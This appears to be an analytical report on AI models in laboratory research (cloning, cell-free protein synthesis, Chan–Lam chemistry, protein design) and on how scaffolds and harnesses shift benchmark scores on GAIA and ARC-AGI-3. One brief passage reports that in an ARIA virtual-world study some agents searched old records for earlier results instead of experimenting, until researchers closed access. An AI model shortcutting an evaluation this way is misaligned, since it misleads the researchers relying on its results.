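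The developers also used ordinary rule-based code, rather than the language model, to translate the finished steps into the robot's file format, because a language model may make mistakes in such long files and the code does not. Some of the system's reliability therefore comes from limiting what the model does.

### GPT-5 and a cloning protocol

Molecular cloning is a routine way to copy a gene. In the first stage, assembly, a biologist joins the gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. In the second, transformation, the biologist puts the plasmid into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to try to improve both stages and get more correct clones from a fixed amount of DNA.

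For assembly, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions in each of five rounds, 44 in all. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and uploaded the results, and the scaffold passed the best ones on to the next round. The prompt stayed the same throughout, and the scientists gave no advice beyond answering clarifying questions. For transformation, GPT-5 proposed 13 protocols in a single round.

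The team measured each proposal only once at this stage, so some of the highest results were probably luck. It therefore retested the top eight assembly reactions, and many of the gains shrank. The best reaction that held up on retesting came from the fifth round. The final figures come from three independent repeats.

That reaction adds two proteins, gp32 and RecA, to a commercial assembly kit. Gp32 untangles the loose ends of the DNA, and RecA helps each end pair with its match. The reaction produced 2.6 times as many clones as the standard protocol. Adding either protein alone produced fewer clones than the standard protocol, which is good evidence that the two work together and that the gain did not come only from the changes in temperature and timing.

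The improvement to transformation was much simpler. GPT-5 suggested spinning the bacteria down in a centrifuge, removing half the liquid and mixing the cells back into the rest before adding the DNA, all at 4°C. This improved transformation 36-fold. Biologists usually avoid such handling because they consider these cells fragile.

OpenAI's headline figure is a 79-fold improvement from both changes together. The new proteins alone gave a 2.6-fold improvement and concentrating the cells alone gave a 36-fold improvement, so the combined figure would have been about 94 if the two effects were fully independent. Adding the proteins to the concentrated cells gave a further factor of about 2.2. Most of the gain therefore came from concentrating the cells, a centrifuge step that GPT-5 proposed without any experimental feedback. The more original change was the new proteins, which came from the five-round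 loop and accounted for a smaller part of the gain.

The method's originality is harder to judge. OpenAI knows of no earlier laboratory method in which RecA and gp32 work together, but its search found similar work. A patent describes RecA working alongside a modified gp32, and each protein separately improved one technique for copying DNA. Other researchers had also concentrated cells, but at an earlier stage of preparation. The combination seems to be new, although its parts were well known, as is common in molecular biology.

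The new proteins are best compared with another additive, a single heat-stable protein that earlier researchers used to raise the efficiency of similar reactions about 2.5-fold. GPT-5's more complicated method did about equally well, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to replace the standard method for most purposes. The comparison with the standard method also favoured GPT-5 somewhat, because the standard reaction runs in one step at one temperature and GPT-5 was free to drop both restrictions. Nobody gave an optimiser or an experienced biologist the same 57 attempts, which would have been a better test.

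A robot later carried out one of GPT-5's first-round protocols from plain-language instructions. It measured a 2.13-fold improvement over the standard method, close to the 2.39-fold that humans got, but produced about a tenth as many colonies.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

Humans still did the pipetting in the cloning project. In the next project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston belonging to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The task was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this process, biologists take the protein-making machinery out of cells and run it in a mixture of DNA, salts, energy sources and other ingredients. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the work. Titer is the amount of protein per volume.

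GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells. A validation program checked each design, robots ran the ones that passed, and the data went back to the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates over six rounds. The cost of producing one standard fluorescent protein fell by 40% compared with the best earlier result in this format. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports a fall to $422 per gram from the $698 achieved by a team led by the bioengineer Michael Jewett. The titer rose by 27%.

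The validation program, an important part of the scaffold, checked whether the reagents were available, the volumes would fit in the wells and the plate had proper controls. GPT-5 needed these checks. Scientific American reports that when the team offered it new reagents, it tried to fit in so many that the volume of water became negative. A few errors got past the program, including a unit conversion mistake that filled plates with nothing but glucose and ribose. But of the 480 plates that Buntz counts as GPT-5's designs, the team found only two with fundamental design flaws after running them.

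In GPT-5's protein synthesis experiments, people chose the problem, the quantity to optimise and the limits of the search. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* that they also prepared reagents, loaded and unloaded plates and supervised the system. OpenAI adds that people had to improve the protocols along the way.

The largest jump in performance came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer with data analysis tools, and the preprint describing Jewett's record. At about the same time, the team switched to a better DNA template and a better cell extract. Because it did not introduce these changes one by one, as an ablation would have, nobody can tell how much of the 40% came from the model's reasoning, how much from reading the competitor's recipe and how much from better materials. Jewett called the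 final recipe "broadly similar" to his own lab's.

Before that change, GPT-5 had proposed, without the preprint or the internet, replacing an expensive group of RNA building blocks, called NTPs, with cheaper ones called NMPs. The same swap was central to Jewett's savings. So the model could find at least one important improvement without copying it from the preprint, although it may have learned of the idea from older papers in its training data.

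The record also applies only to small reactions in 384-well plates, where oxygen is scarce. Jewett's group had reached $55 per gram in slightly larger reactions and $36 in four-millilitre reactions, both with extra oxygen. GPT-5's recipes suit the low-oxygen conditions of robotic labs, which makes them useful to companies that run these labs, and Ginkgo already sells the improved mixture. But the mixture is not the cheapest known way to make the protein, and the team tested no other protein.

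A conventional optimiser is an obvious alternative for this kind of task, since the ingredients have quantities and the result is a single number. OpenAI notes that several earlier groups had used machine learning on the same problem, but its account includes no run in which a conventional optimiser had the same robots and the same number of tries. Buntz counts more than 29,000 distinct mixtures, which is fewer than OpenAI does but about 24 times the 1,231 in the study that set the previous record. With that many tries, a much simpler search method might also have improved on the record.

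### A chemistry problem that the model narrowed down

The model had more freedom in the project with Molecule.one, a chemistry company. Between 4 March and 4 June 2026, GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, the company's AI system, which controls an automated laboratory. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes the resulting improvement to the Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-catalysed reaction that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds, which are common in medicines. The reaction usually gives low yields with primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds found in many drugs.

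OpenAI correctly says that the system had an open-ended goal and identified the sulfonamide problem independently, but humans had already narrowed the field. In their prompts, they asked whether a given strategy could improve a given class of reactions, and the Chan–Lam coupling was one of those classes. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists picked four of the highest-ranked to test in the laboratory.

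OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* gives an unusually detailed account of how the model arrived at its proposal. The account is an edited summary, so it may make the reasoning look tidier than it was. GPT-5.4 began with environmentally friendlier solvents and at first avoided sulfonamides because they seemed likely to make the products hard to identify. It returned to them after examining a study by Gandhi and colleagues, who had run 3,904 such reactions and found that success depended heavily on the starting materials. Chemists then told the model to keep these starting materials and vary the conditions.

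GPT-5.4 added TEMPO, a mild oxidant that chemists already combine with copper in other reactions, only at this second stage. It included TEMPO as an "uncertain mechanistic probe" to investigate how the reaction worked, and did not predict that it would raise the yield. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, Molecule.one's project lead, writing as sjastrzebski, calls the outcome "engineered serendipity". With fewer experiments, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the effect. The same post describes some of the model's chemical reasoning as unclear or simplistic.

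Maria turned the proposal into detailed instructions, and humans corrected them slightly, mainly to avoid a solvent that might have reacted with the stronger oxidants. The first campaign compared 10 oxidants under 53 sets of conditions on 96 pairs of starting materials, 5,088 reactions in all. TEMPO was the only oxidant that clearly helped. A second campaign of 4,992 reactions varied the amounts, the temperature and other conditions. Under the best conditions, the average yield was 25.2%, compared with 16.6% without an oxidant. The share of reactions with a yield above 30%, a more practical measure for a chemist who needs a particular molecule, rose from 15.6% to 37.5%.

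There is strong evidence that TEMPO caused the improvement. In *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues found that yields generally rose with the amount of TEMPO, and that a chemical with a similar shape but without TEMPO's reactive group performed significantly worse. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials, and TEMPO raised the yield in 11 of them. Ten of the pairs tested a wider range of boronic acids, the partner that supplies the carbon, nine of which had not appeared in the robotic screens. TEMPO helped with eight of these ten, so the effect was not limited to the chemicals the system had used to tune the conditions.

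Rzymkowski and colleagues claim only to be the first to show that TEMPO improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides. In one of the original Chan–Lam studies, TEMPO had only occasionally worked better than oxygen from the air. The team found two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO or a close relative, neither of them for sulfonamides. Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint, and OpenAI reports that they supported its novelty. The acknowledgements thank two people who would know the earlier work well: Patrick Lam, after whom the reaction is partly named, and Abigail Doyle, whose group ran the 3,904 reactions.

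The baseline in these experiments was the same reaction without an oxidant. That is the right comparison for measuring TEMPO's effect, but it does not show that the new recipe beats the best published one, which used other solvents. Once TEMPO was on the list of candidates, an ordinary grid of experiments would have found its effect just as well as optimisation software. The model's main contribution was putting TEMPO on that list, which was not trivial because chemists had largely overlooked it for this reaction for more than two decades.

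TEMPO was also one of four proposals that reached the laboratory. Experiments supported two of the others and disproved the fourth, though analysis of these three continues. The high success rate of three in four applies only to proposals that had passed both the model's ranking and the chemists' judgement, not to the thousands that GPT-5.4 generated. On 30 November 2026, Molecule.one announced another near-autonomous result, this time with Google's Gemini 4. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the two systems conceived and validated a new way of forming carbon–carbon bonds in 31 days.

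### Proteins designed with specialised help

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Designers usually choose a shape first and then look for an amino acid sequence that will fold into it. Biologists have specialised AI models for both jobs. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models doing the same work by reasoning and writing code.

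In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five medically important targets. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then supplied the sequences, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. Onava, OpenAI's research partner, tested 322 of the candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. Of those 35, 18 bound to IL-17A, an immune protein, and only one bound to TrkA.

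The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of a combination of models. To measure GPT-6.2's contribution, OpenAI would have had to put shapes from another source through the same sequence model and selection. A separate experiment isolated the other half of the job, writing the sequences. GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for existing small proteins, and the success rate varied greatly by target, from 75 of 88 for one to 8 of 59 for another. For three unpublished structures, 14 of 107 proteins bound.

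RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, is the natural baseline. Its developers originally reported higher laboratory success rates than GPT-6.2's, but according to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that such rates depend on how strictly a team filters its designs and how it defines binding. In computer tests, GPT-6.2's designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's. A newer internal model scored higher than RFdiffusion, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the criteria in one benchmark, against 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. OpenAI's laboratory results are for GPT-6.2, not the newer model.

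Some scientists suspect that the models are partly reproducing proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The unpublished structures help to test this suspicion. For one of them, GPT-6.2 wrote two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. A model that had memorised one answer would be unlikely to produce two such different sequences. But an unpublished structure may resemble published ones, and one example cannot rule out memorisation in the other designs. OpenAI's head of life sciences research, Joy Jiao, described the work as a proof of feasibility and said that key stages still need specialised systems.

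Success rates depend heavily on whether they count targets or designs. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. This result isn't directly comparable with the 10.9% figure, which counts individual designs. Counted by target, GPT-6.2 succeeded on all five, including the one for which a single design worked.

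### Who did which step

The table compares the projects. A dash means that the project did not include the step or that the published accounts do not attribute it to anyone.

| Project | Problem | Hypothesis | Design | Run | Interpretation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist, 2023 | Human | — | Model (GPT-4) | Robots, on the model's commands | — | — |
| A-Lab, as of 2026 | Humans | — | AI agent | Robots; humans fix faults | AI agent; humans verify | AI agent proposes, humans decide |
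| AutoLabs, 2025 | Human | Human | Models, with the scaffold's calculation tools | Robot; scaffold writes its file | — | — |
| Cloning, 2025 | Humans | Model (GPT-5) | Model | Humans; robot in one test | Model; humans retested the best | Model; scaffold passed on the best results |
| Ginkgo, 2026 | Humans | Model (GPT-5) | Model; scaffold rejected impossible plates | Robots; humans prepared and loaded | Model | Model; humans added tools and better materials |
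| Molecule.one, 2026 | Humans chose the reaction, model (GPT-5.4) the starting materials | Model, with human steering | Model and Maria; humans corrected details | Robots; humans repeated 14 pairs by hand | Maria and model | Model and Maria |
| GPT-6 proteins, 2026 | Humans | — | Model (GPT-6.2) and specialised models | Onava's laboratory | — | — |

Humans set the overall goal in every row. The models' share of the work grew most in the middle columns, where GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 formed hypotheses and revised them in response to data. The robots' share depends more on the laboratory than on the model. GPT-5 worked with people who did the experiments by hand in one project and with a robotic lab in the next. A claim that AI "ran" 36,000 experiments therefore partly describes what Ginkgo's equipment did.

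### Discovery without a textbook, and a simple optimiser

In all these projects, the model had been trained on much of the relevant science, so it may have recalled some ideas instead of working them out. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British government research funding agency ARIA, tried to avoid this problem in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* by inventing the science. They built five virtual worlds for chemistry, physics, ecology, genetics and causal relationships, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. The model could discover these rules only by experimenting with simulated instruments.

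Every model ran in the same scaffold, called Albert, which makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the models. One agent explores the world, another proposes hypotheses, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment. A fifth summarises old records when they grow too long. The loop continues until the system submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. In each of the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Newer models did considerably better than older ones. These results are good evidence that language models can do more than repeat rules they have already seen, at least in small worlds with reliable instruments.

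The scoring was generous, however. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run, so the scores show what a model can sometimes do. They also did not subtract points for false rules, which could do harm in a real laboratory, as the A-Lab's correction shows.

In early runs, some agents also searched old records, when these were visible, for earlier results instead of doing their own experiments. A working scientist should read earlier results, but here it meant that the runs were no longer independent, so the researchers closed off access. Similarly, GPT-5's use of Jewett's preprint in the Ginkgo project was a sensible way to lower the cost of a protein, but it made the result weaker evidence of independent discovery.

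Rowstron and Chadha also compared the models with ordinary software, which the cloning and Ginkgo projects did not do. In this test, the model had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material. Measurements were noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. The researchers ran four models 50 times in each of several versions of Albert. In the simplest version, the model used the instruments directly. In others, it could write its own programs, keep general advice from earlier runs, or do both. The ordinary software was a fixed optimiser that the researchers wrote with the help of a coding tool, knowing the problem in advance.

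Adding features to the scaffold did surprisingly little by itself to improve results. Some models wrote useful programs, while others spent their budget on debugging or on searches too large for their computer. When allowed to write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Which model is the better experimenter depends on how expensive or laborious each experiment is. In a lab like Ginkgo's, where robots can run thousands of reactions in a round, Gemini's approach may well be worthwhile. But scientists carried out GPT-5's cloning reactions by hand, and 159 experiments would have been nearly three times the number in all of that project's initial screens.

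## The GAIA experiment: same models, different scaffolds

In most of the laboratory projects, the tools, instructions or materials changed along with the model, so nobody could tell how much each contributed. Starace (2026) tried to change only the scaffold in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published in June 2026. The experiment ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions. For some models, the choice of scaffold changed the score by more than 20 percentage points.

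GAIA is a set of 466 tasks for general-purpose assistants. A task may require browsing the web, reading a file and reasoning through several steps, and an automatic scorer checks the final answer. Starace used 53 questions from level 1, the easiest of three levels, and 86 from level 2. The models were three developers' flagships (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) and two smaller Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The plan called for 6,255 runs, with three attempts per question. Starace publicly registered the predictions and analysis before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

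### Three ways to organise the work

ReAct, the simplest scaffold, is the basic loop of command and result, and the model decides on each step as it goes.

Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work between three roles. The planner writes a short list of next steps but may not use tools or answer the question. The actor follows the list, uses the tools and submits an answer. The rater decides whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If not, it gives a reason, and the planner revises the list. The rater has no answer key, so it can only catch mistakes the model can recognise.

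The planner-then-executor scaffold has two stages. The model writes a detailed plan without using any tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt to carry out. The scaffold has no step for returning to the planner if the plan turns out to be poor.

### Gaps of up to 28 points

An unexpected error code from Anthropic's web-page tool cut short 314 runs of the Claude models. The table shows level 2 accuracy without those runs. The gap is the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst scaffolds.

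| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models fitted this prediction at level 1, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap in the experiment. A statistical test across all the models confirmed that the scaffold's effect varies between models, but not in the predicted direction, so Starace rejected the prediction.

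Two explanations are plausible, and the data are not enough to tell which is right. When the task is hard, a poor scaffold may leave more of a strong model's ability unused. Or the level 1 questions may be too easy to show a difference, since Opus scored above 80% on them in every scaffold.

The scaffold also affected which model scored highest. Opus came last of the three flagships with ReAct and first with Planner-Actor-Rater. GPT-5.5 led Gemini by seven points with ReAct and trailed it by four with planner-then-executor, though margins that small could be due to chance. Starace cites a broader 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which scores changed with the scaffold but the ranking of the systems stayed fairly stable. Changes of rank are probably most common among models with similar scores.

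At level 2, the models made fewer tool calls with the more structured scaffolds, averaging about nine per attempt with Planner-Actor-Rater and about six with planner-then-executor, compared with 22 with ReAct. When a tool call failed, they still reached the right answer 57% of the time with Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% with planner-then-executor, compared with 38% with ReAct. Gemini with planner-then-executor was both the most accurate combination at level 2 and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater.

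### Missing runs and unequal tools

The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out the faulty runs, all of which occurred in the two scaffolds with a planner. This may be too generous to those scaffolds. Starace traced the error to runs in which the software had already cleared earlier web addresses from the model's context to save space. This happens in long runs, which probably involve harder questions, so leaving them out removes hard questions from the two planner scaffolds but not from ReAct. Counting the faulty runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, but that is too harsh because many of them would have succeeded. If the 43 faulty Opus runs with Planner-Actor-Rater had succeeded at ReAct's rate of 56%, the gap would be about 23 points.

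The unequal tools are a more serious problem. The two scaffolds with a planner had a web search tool and a text editor. ReAct kept its standard tools, which included a web browser but no search tool or editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the scaffold's way of working. The browser may also partly explain ReAct's high number of tool calls.

Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so tools can't explain differences between their scores. For Opus at level 2, the two scaffolds differed by only one point, so almost all of its 28-point gap could come from the search tool. Haiku did 26 points better with Planner-Actor-Rater, Gemini did 11 points better with planner-then-executor, and the differences for Sonnet and GPT-5.5 were small enough to be chance.

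This changes how to read the rejected prediction. With equal tools, the gap between scaffolds at level 2 was 26 points for Haiku, about 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. Gemini is the exception, a flagship model that still gained 11 points from a better scaffold. The experiment gives good evidence that strong models can depend heavily on the scaffold and tools together, but much weaker evidence that they depend more than weak models do on how the scaffold organises the work.

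The way Starace measures the gap also exaggerates small effects. Even if the three scaffolds are equally good, chance will nearly always make the best score higher than the worst. Starace calls GPT-5.5's six-point gap borderline. But in the direct comparison of planner-then-executor with ReAct, the plausible range for the difference runs from slightly below zero to 13 points, so the scaffold may have made no difference to GPT-5.5.

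All the models also ran with their reasoning mode off. The original plan was to turn it on, but trial runs showed that reasoning made costs unpredictable. The comparison is still fair because the setting was the same throughout, but the scores are lower bounds on what these models could do. A written plan may also help a model less if it already plans in its reasoning before it acts, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller with reasoning on.

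Of the 6,255 runs, 348 ended early, all of them with Claude models. The results for Gemini and GPT-5.5 are complete. The answers to these questions are public, so contamination may have raised the scores, especially at level 1, where the best combinations reached about 85%. Contamination is less likely to explain why one model scores differently in two scaffolds.

The most reliable findings are the two large gaps between scaffolds with the same tools. Haiku's 26-point gap shrinks only to 20 points if the faulty runs count as failures, and Gemini had no faulty runs. Haiku did much worse with the scaffold that suited Gemini best, so testers cannot assume that the best scaffold for one model will be the best for another.

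### How large is the elicitation gap elsewhere?

An older comparison shows a gap of similar size on a benchmark other than GAIA. In a 2025 paper on forecasting the abilities of AI agents, Pimpale and colleagues compared low and high elicitation effort on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects. Starace reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low effort and 62.2% with high effort. The gap is nearly 30 points, but the comparison covers only one benchmark and one model, which is now mainly of historical interest.

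Scaffolds seem to matter less when the model has nothing to look up or carry out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored about 60,000 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, which test for problems such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. On average, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold changed the safety score by less than two points. A third scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate workers, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because most of the workers never saw the multiple-choice options.

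However, the effects behind these averages varied widely between models. With the question-splitting scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy test and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. A scaffold with an average effect near zero can therefore still change a particular model's score.

Another way to close the elicitation gap is to use several models and several attempts. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten attempts per question, and calculated how well an ideal selector would do. A selector that always picked the model most likely to answer a given question correctly would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model. One that could choose from ten attempts by every model, and always recognised a right answer, would make 82% fewer.

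The second figure is an extreme form of pass@k. If model l solves a question with probability p_l, and each of the L models gets k attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)^k × (1 − p₂)^k × … × (1 − p_L)^k

Ten attempts by each of 21 models make 210 attempts per question. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The calculation also assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing.

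The paper's subtitle, which says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, is misleading. The 82% is the average reduction in errors across the 16 benchmarks, many of which were nearly solved already. On one set of Python exercises, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, which counts as a 100% reduction in errors. Average accuracy across all the benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 95.2%, at about 55 times the cost. The gain was more impressive on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder test in which agents work at a computer's command line, where accuracy rose from 40.8% to 74.2%.

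Fowler and colleagues, all affiliated with Martian, which develops software for choosing between models, describe this performance as achievable today. Tests of existing selection software do not support this claim. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten selection methods using 33 models and found that most performed about equally well. Several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline, and all fell well short of the ideal selector. The calculation is best read as an upper limit on what current models could achieve together.

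### Published tests lag behind the models

Published tests can also be a poor guide to what AI can do now, because many use models that were already outdated. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluate language models. They compared the models in these papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. For this they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150.

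Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier, and the lag was growing by about four points a year. The median lag was about 1.3 times the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

The size of the lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full report when testing took place. The researchers had to estimate the date for the rest, and an estimate that is too late makes a model look more outdated than it was. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median lag was only 3.52 points. Teams that report test dates may also be quicker to test new models, so the true figure for the whole literature could lie between this one and the estimate for all papers.

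Readers can easily miss the lag, because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21.2% of the papers on models with a reasoning mode say anywhere whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions are wrong. But a failure by an old model with no tools and no reasoning tells us very little about the best current models.

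### GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% or 62.7%?

OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows how much a change of scaffold can affect a headline. It gives the new model a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25%.

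The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, did its own tests of Astra with two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it grows too long.

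The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so its high score did not depend on OpenAI choosing a favourable level. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra did far better with the adapter than it did at maximum effort without it. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The best one cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

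ARC Prize's figures therefore support the 99.9% result. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including its own, compared it with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used a different harness, the Standard one. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now reports both conditions, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain the difference.

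### The bare model, ordinary tools or the best system

The two scores reflect a disagreement about what counts as the model's own ability. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, its official leaderboard excluded custom scaffolds because the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built software around it. In the foundation's example, reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The human strategy built into the harness had not given the model an ability it could use elsewhere.

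But in a game that takes hundreds of moves, some software has to control what the model remembers, so no model is tested entirely without a scaffold. OpenAI made this point in July 2026 after looking into Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its models train with them and its products use them.

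ARC Prize's co-founder, François Chollet, largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use. Models from different companies may then run under different conditions, which Chollet considers acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. This rule seems sensible because it keeps human solutions out of the test without penalising a model for losing memory it normally has.

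Others want to know what the best possible system can do. NVIDIA (2026) put Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% on ARC-AGI-3 by itself, into an agent system called AVO and reached 100%. NVIDIA presents this as evidence that good system design, and not just a better model, can produce frontier performance. The best system's score is often the most relevant measure for safety, because an attacker can use any scaffold that works. It is a poor way to compare models, though, because it also depends on the engineers' skill.

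The choice therefore depends on what the tester wants to know. A customer needs to know how a model performs with its ordinary tools, while a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know what a determined team could get it to do. Any of the three can show that a new model has crossed a capability threshold if the old and new models are tested the same way.

### Swapping the model, then the scaffold

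*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) distinguishes scaffolds that extend a model's ability from those that substitute for an ability it lacks. Reynolds gives the example of a model that answers well when it can search a database but makes things up when it can't, and argues that the good score measured the database. That objection is fair for a general knowledge quiz, where the search tool substitutes for memory, but less so for a research task, where finding and using sources is part of the skill.

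To apply this distinction, testers should hold the scaffold fixed and swap the model, then hold the model fixed and swap the scaffold. If a much weaker model does just as well in the same scaffold, the success is probably due to the scaffold, or the task is easy. If a new model succeeds in several scaffolds built by different people, and older models fail in all of them, the success is mainly due to the model. Rowstron and Chadha did the first half of this test when they ran every model in Albert, as did the AutoLabs developers when they replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini.

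Four scores are enough for a simple version. Let S(m, s) be the score of model m in scaffold s. With a strong and a weak model, and a plain and an elaborate scaffold, one can calculate

D = [S(strong, elaborate) − S(weak, elaborate)] − [S(strong, plain) − S(weak, plain)]

If D is positive, the elaborate scaffold widens the gap between the models, which suggests that it builds on an ability only the strong model has. If D is negative, the scaffold narrows the gap, as expected if it supplies something the weak model lacks.

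In Starace's level 2 results, Opus led Haiku by 24 points with ReAct and by 58 with planner-then-executor, so D is about 34. Planner-then-executor and its search tool clearly helped the stronger model more. The result reverses for GPT-5.5 and Opus. GPT-5.5 led by 21 points with ReAct, but the two were level with planner-then-executor, so D is about −21. The new scaffold and tools may have made up for a weakness that Opus had with the browser. But both models scored about 82%, and if no model can solve most of the remaining questions, their scores would converge anyway. The test works best on tasks where both models still have room to improve.

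The ARC-AGI-3 results make a rougher comparison possible.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8%; 13.3% on the public games | 38.3% on the public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so the comparison with Sol is not exact. Even so, replacing Sol with Astra adds about 50 to 60 points with either harness, while changing the harness adds 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Astra's gain might have been larger if scores were not capped at 100%. Most of the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% seems to come from the model.

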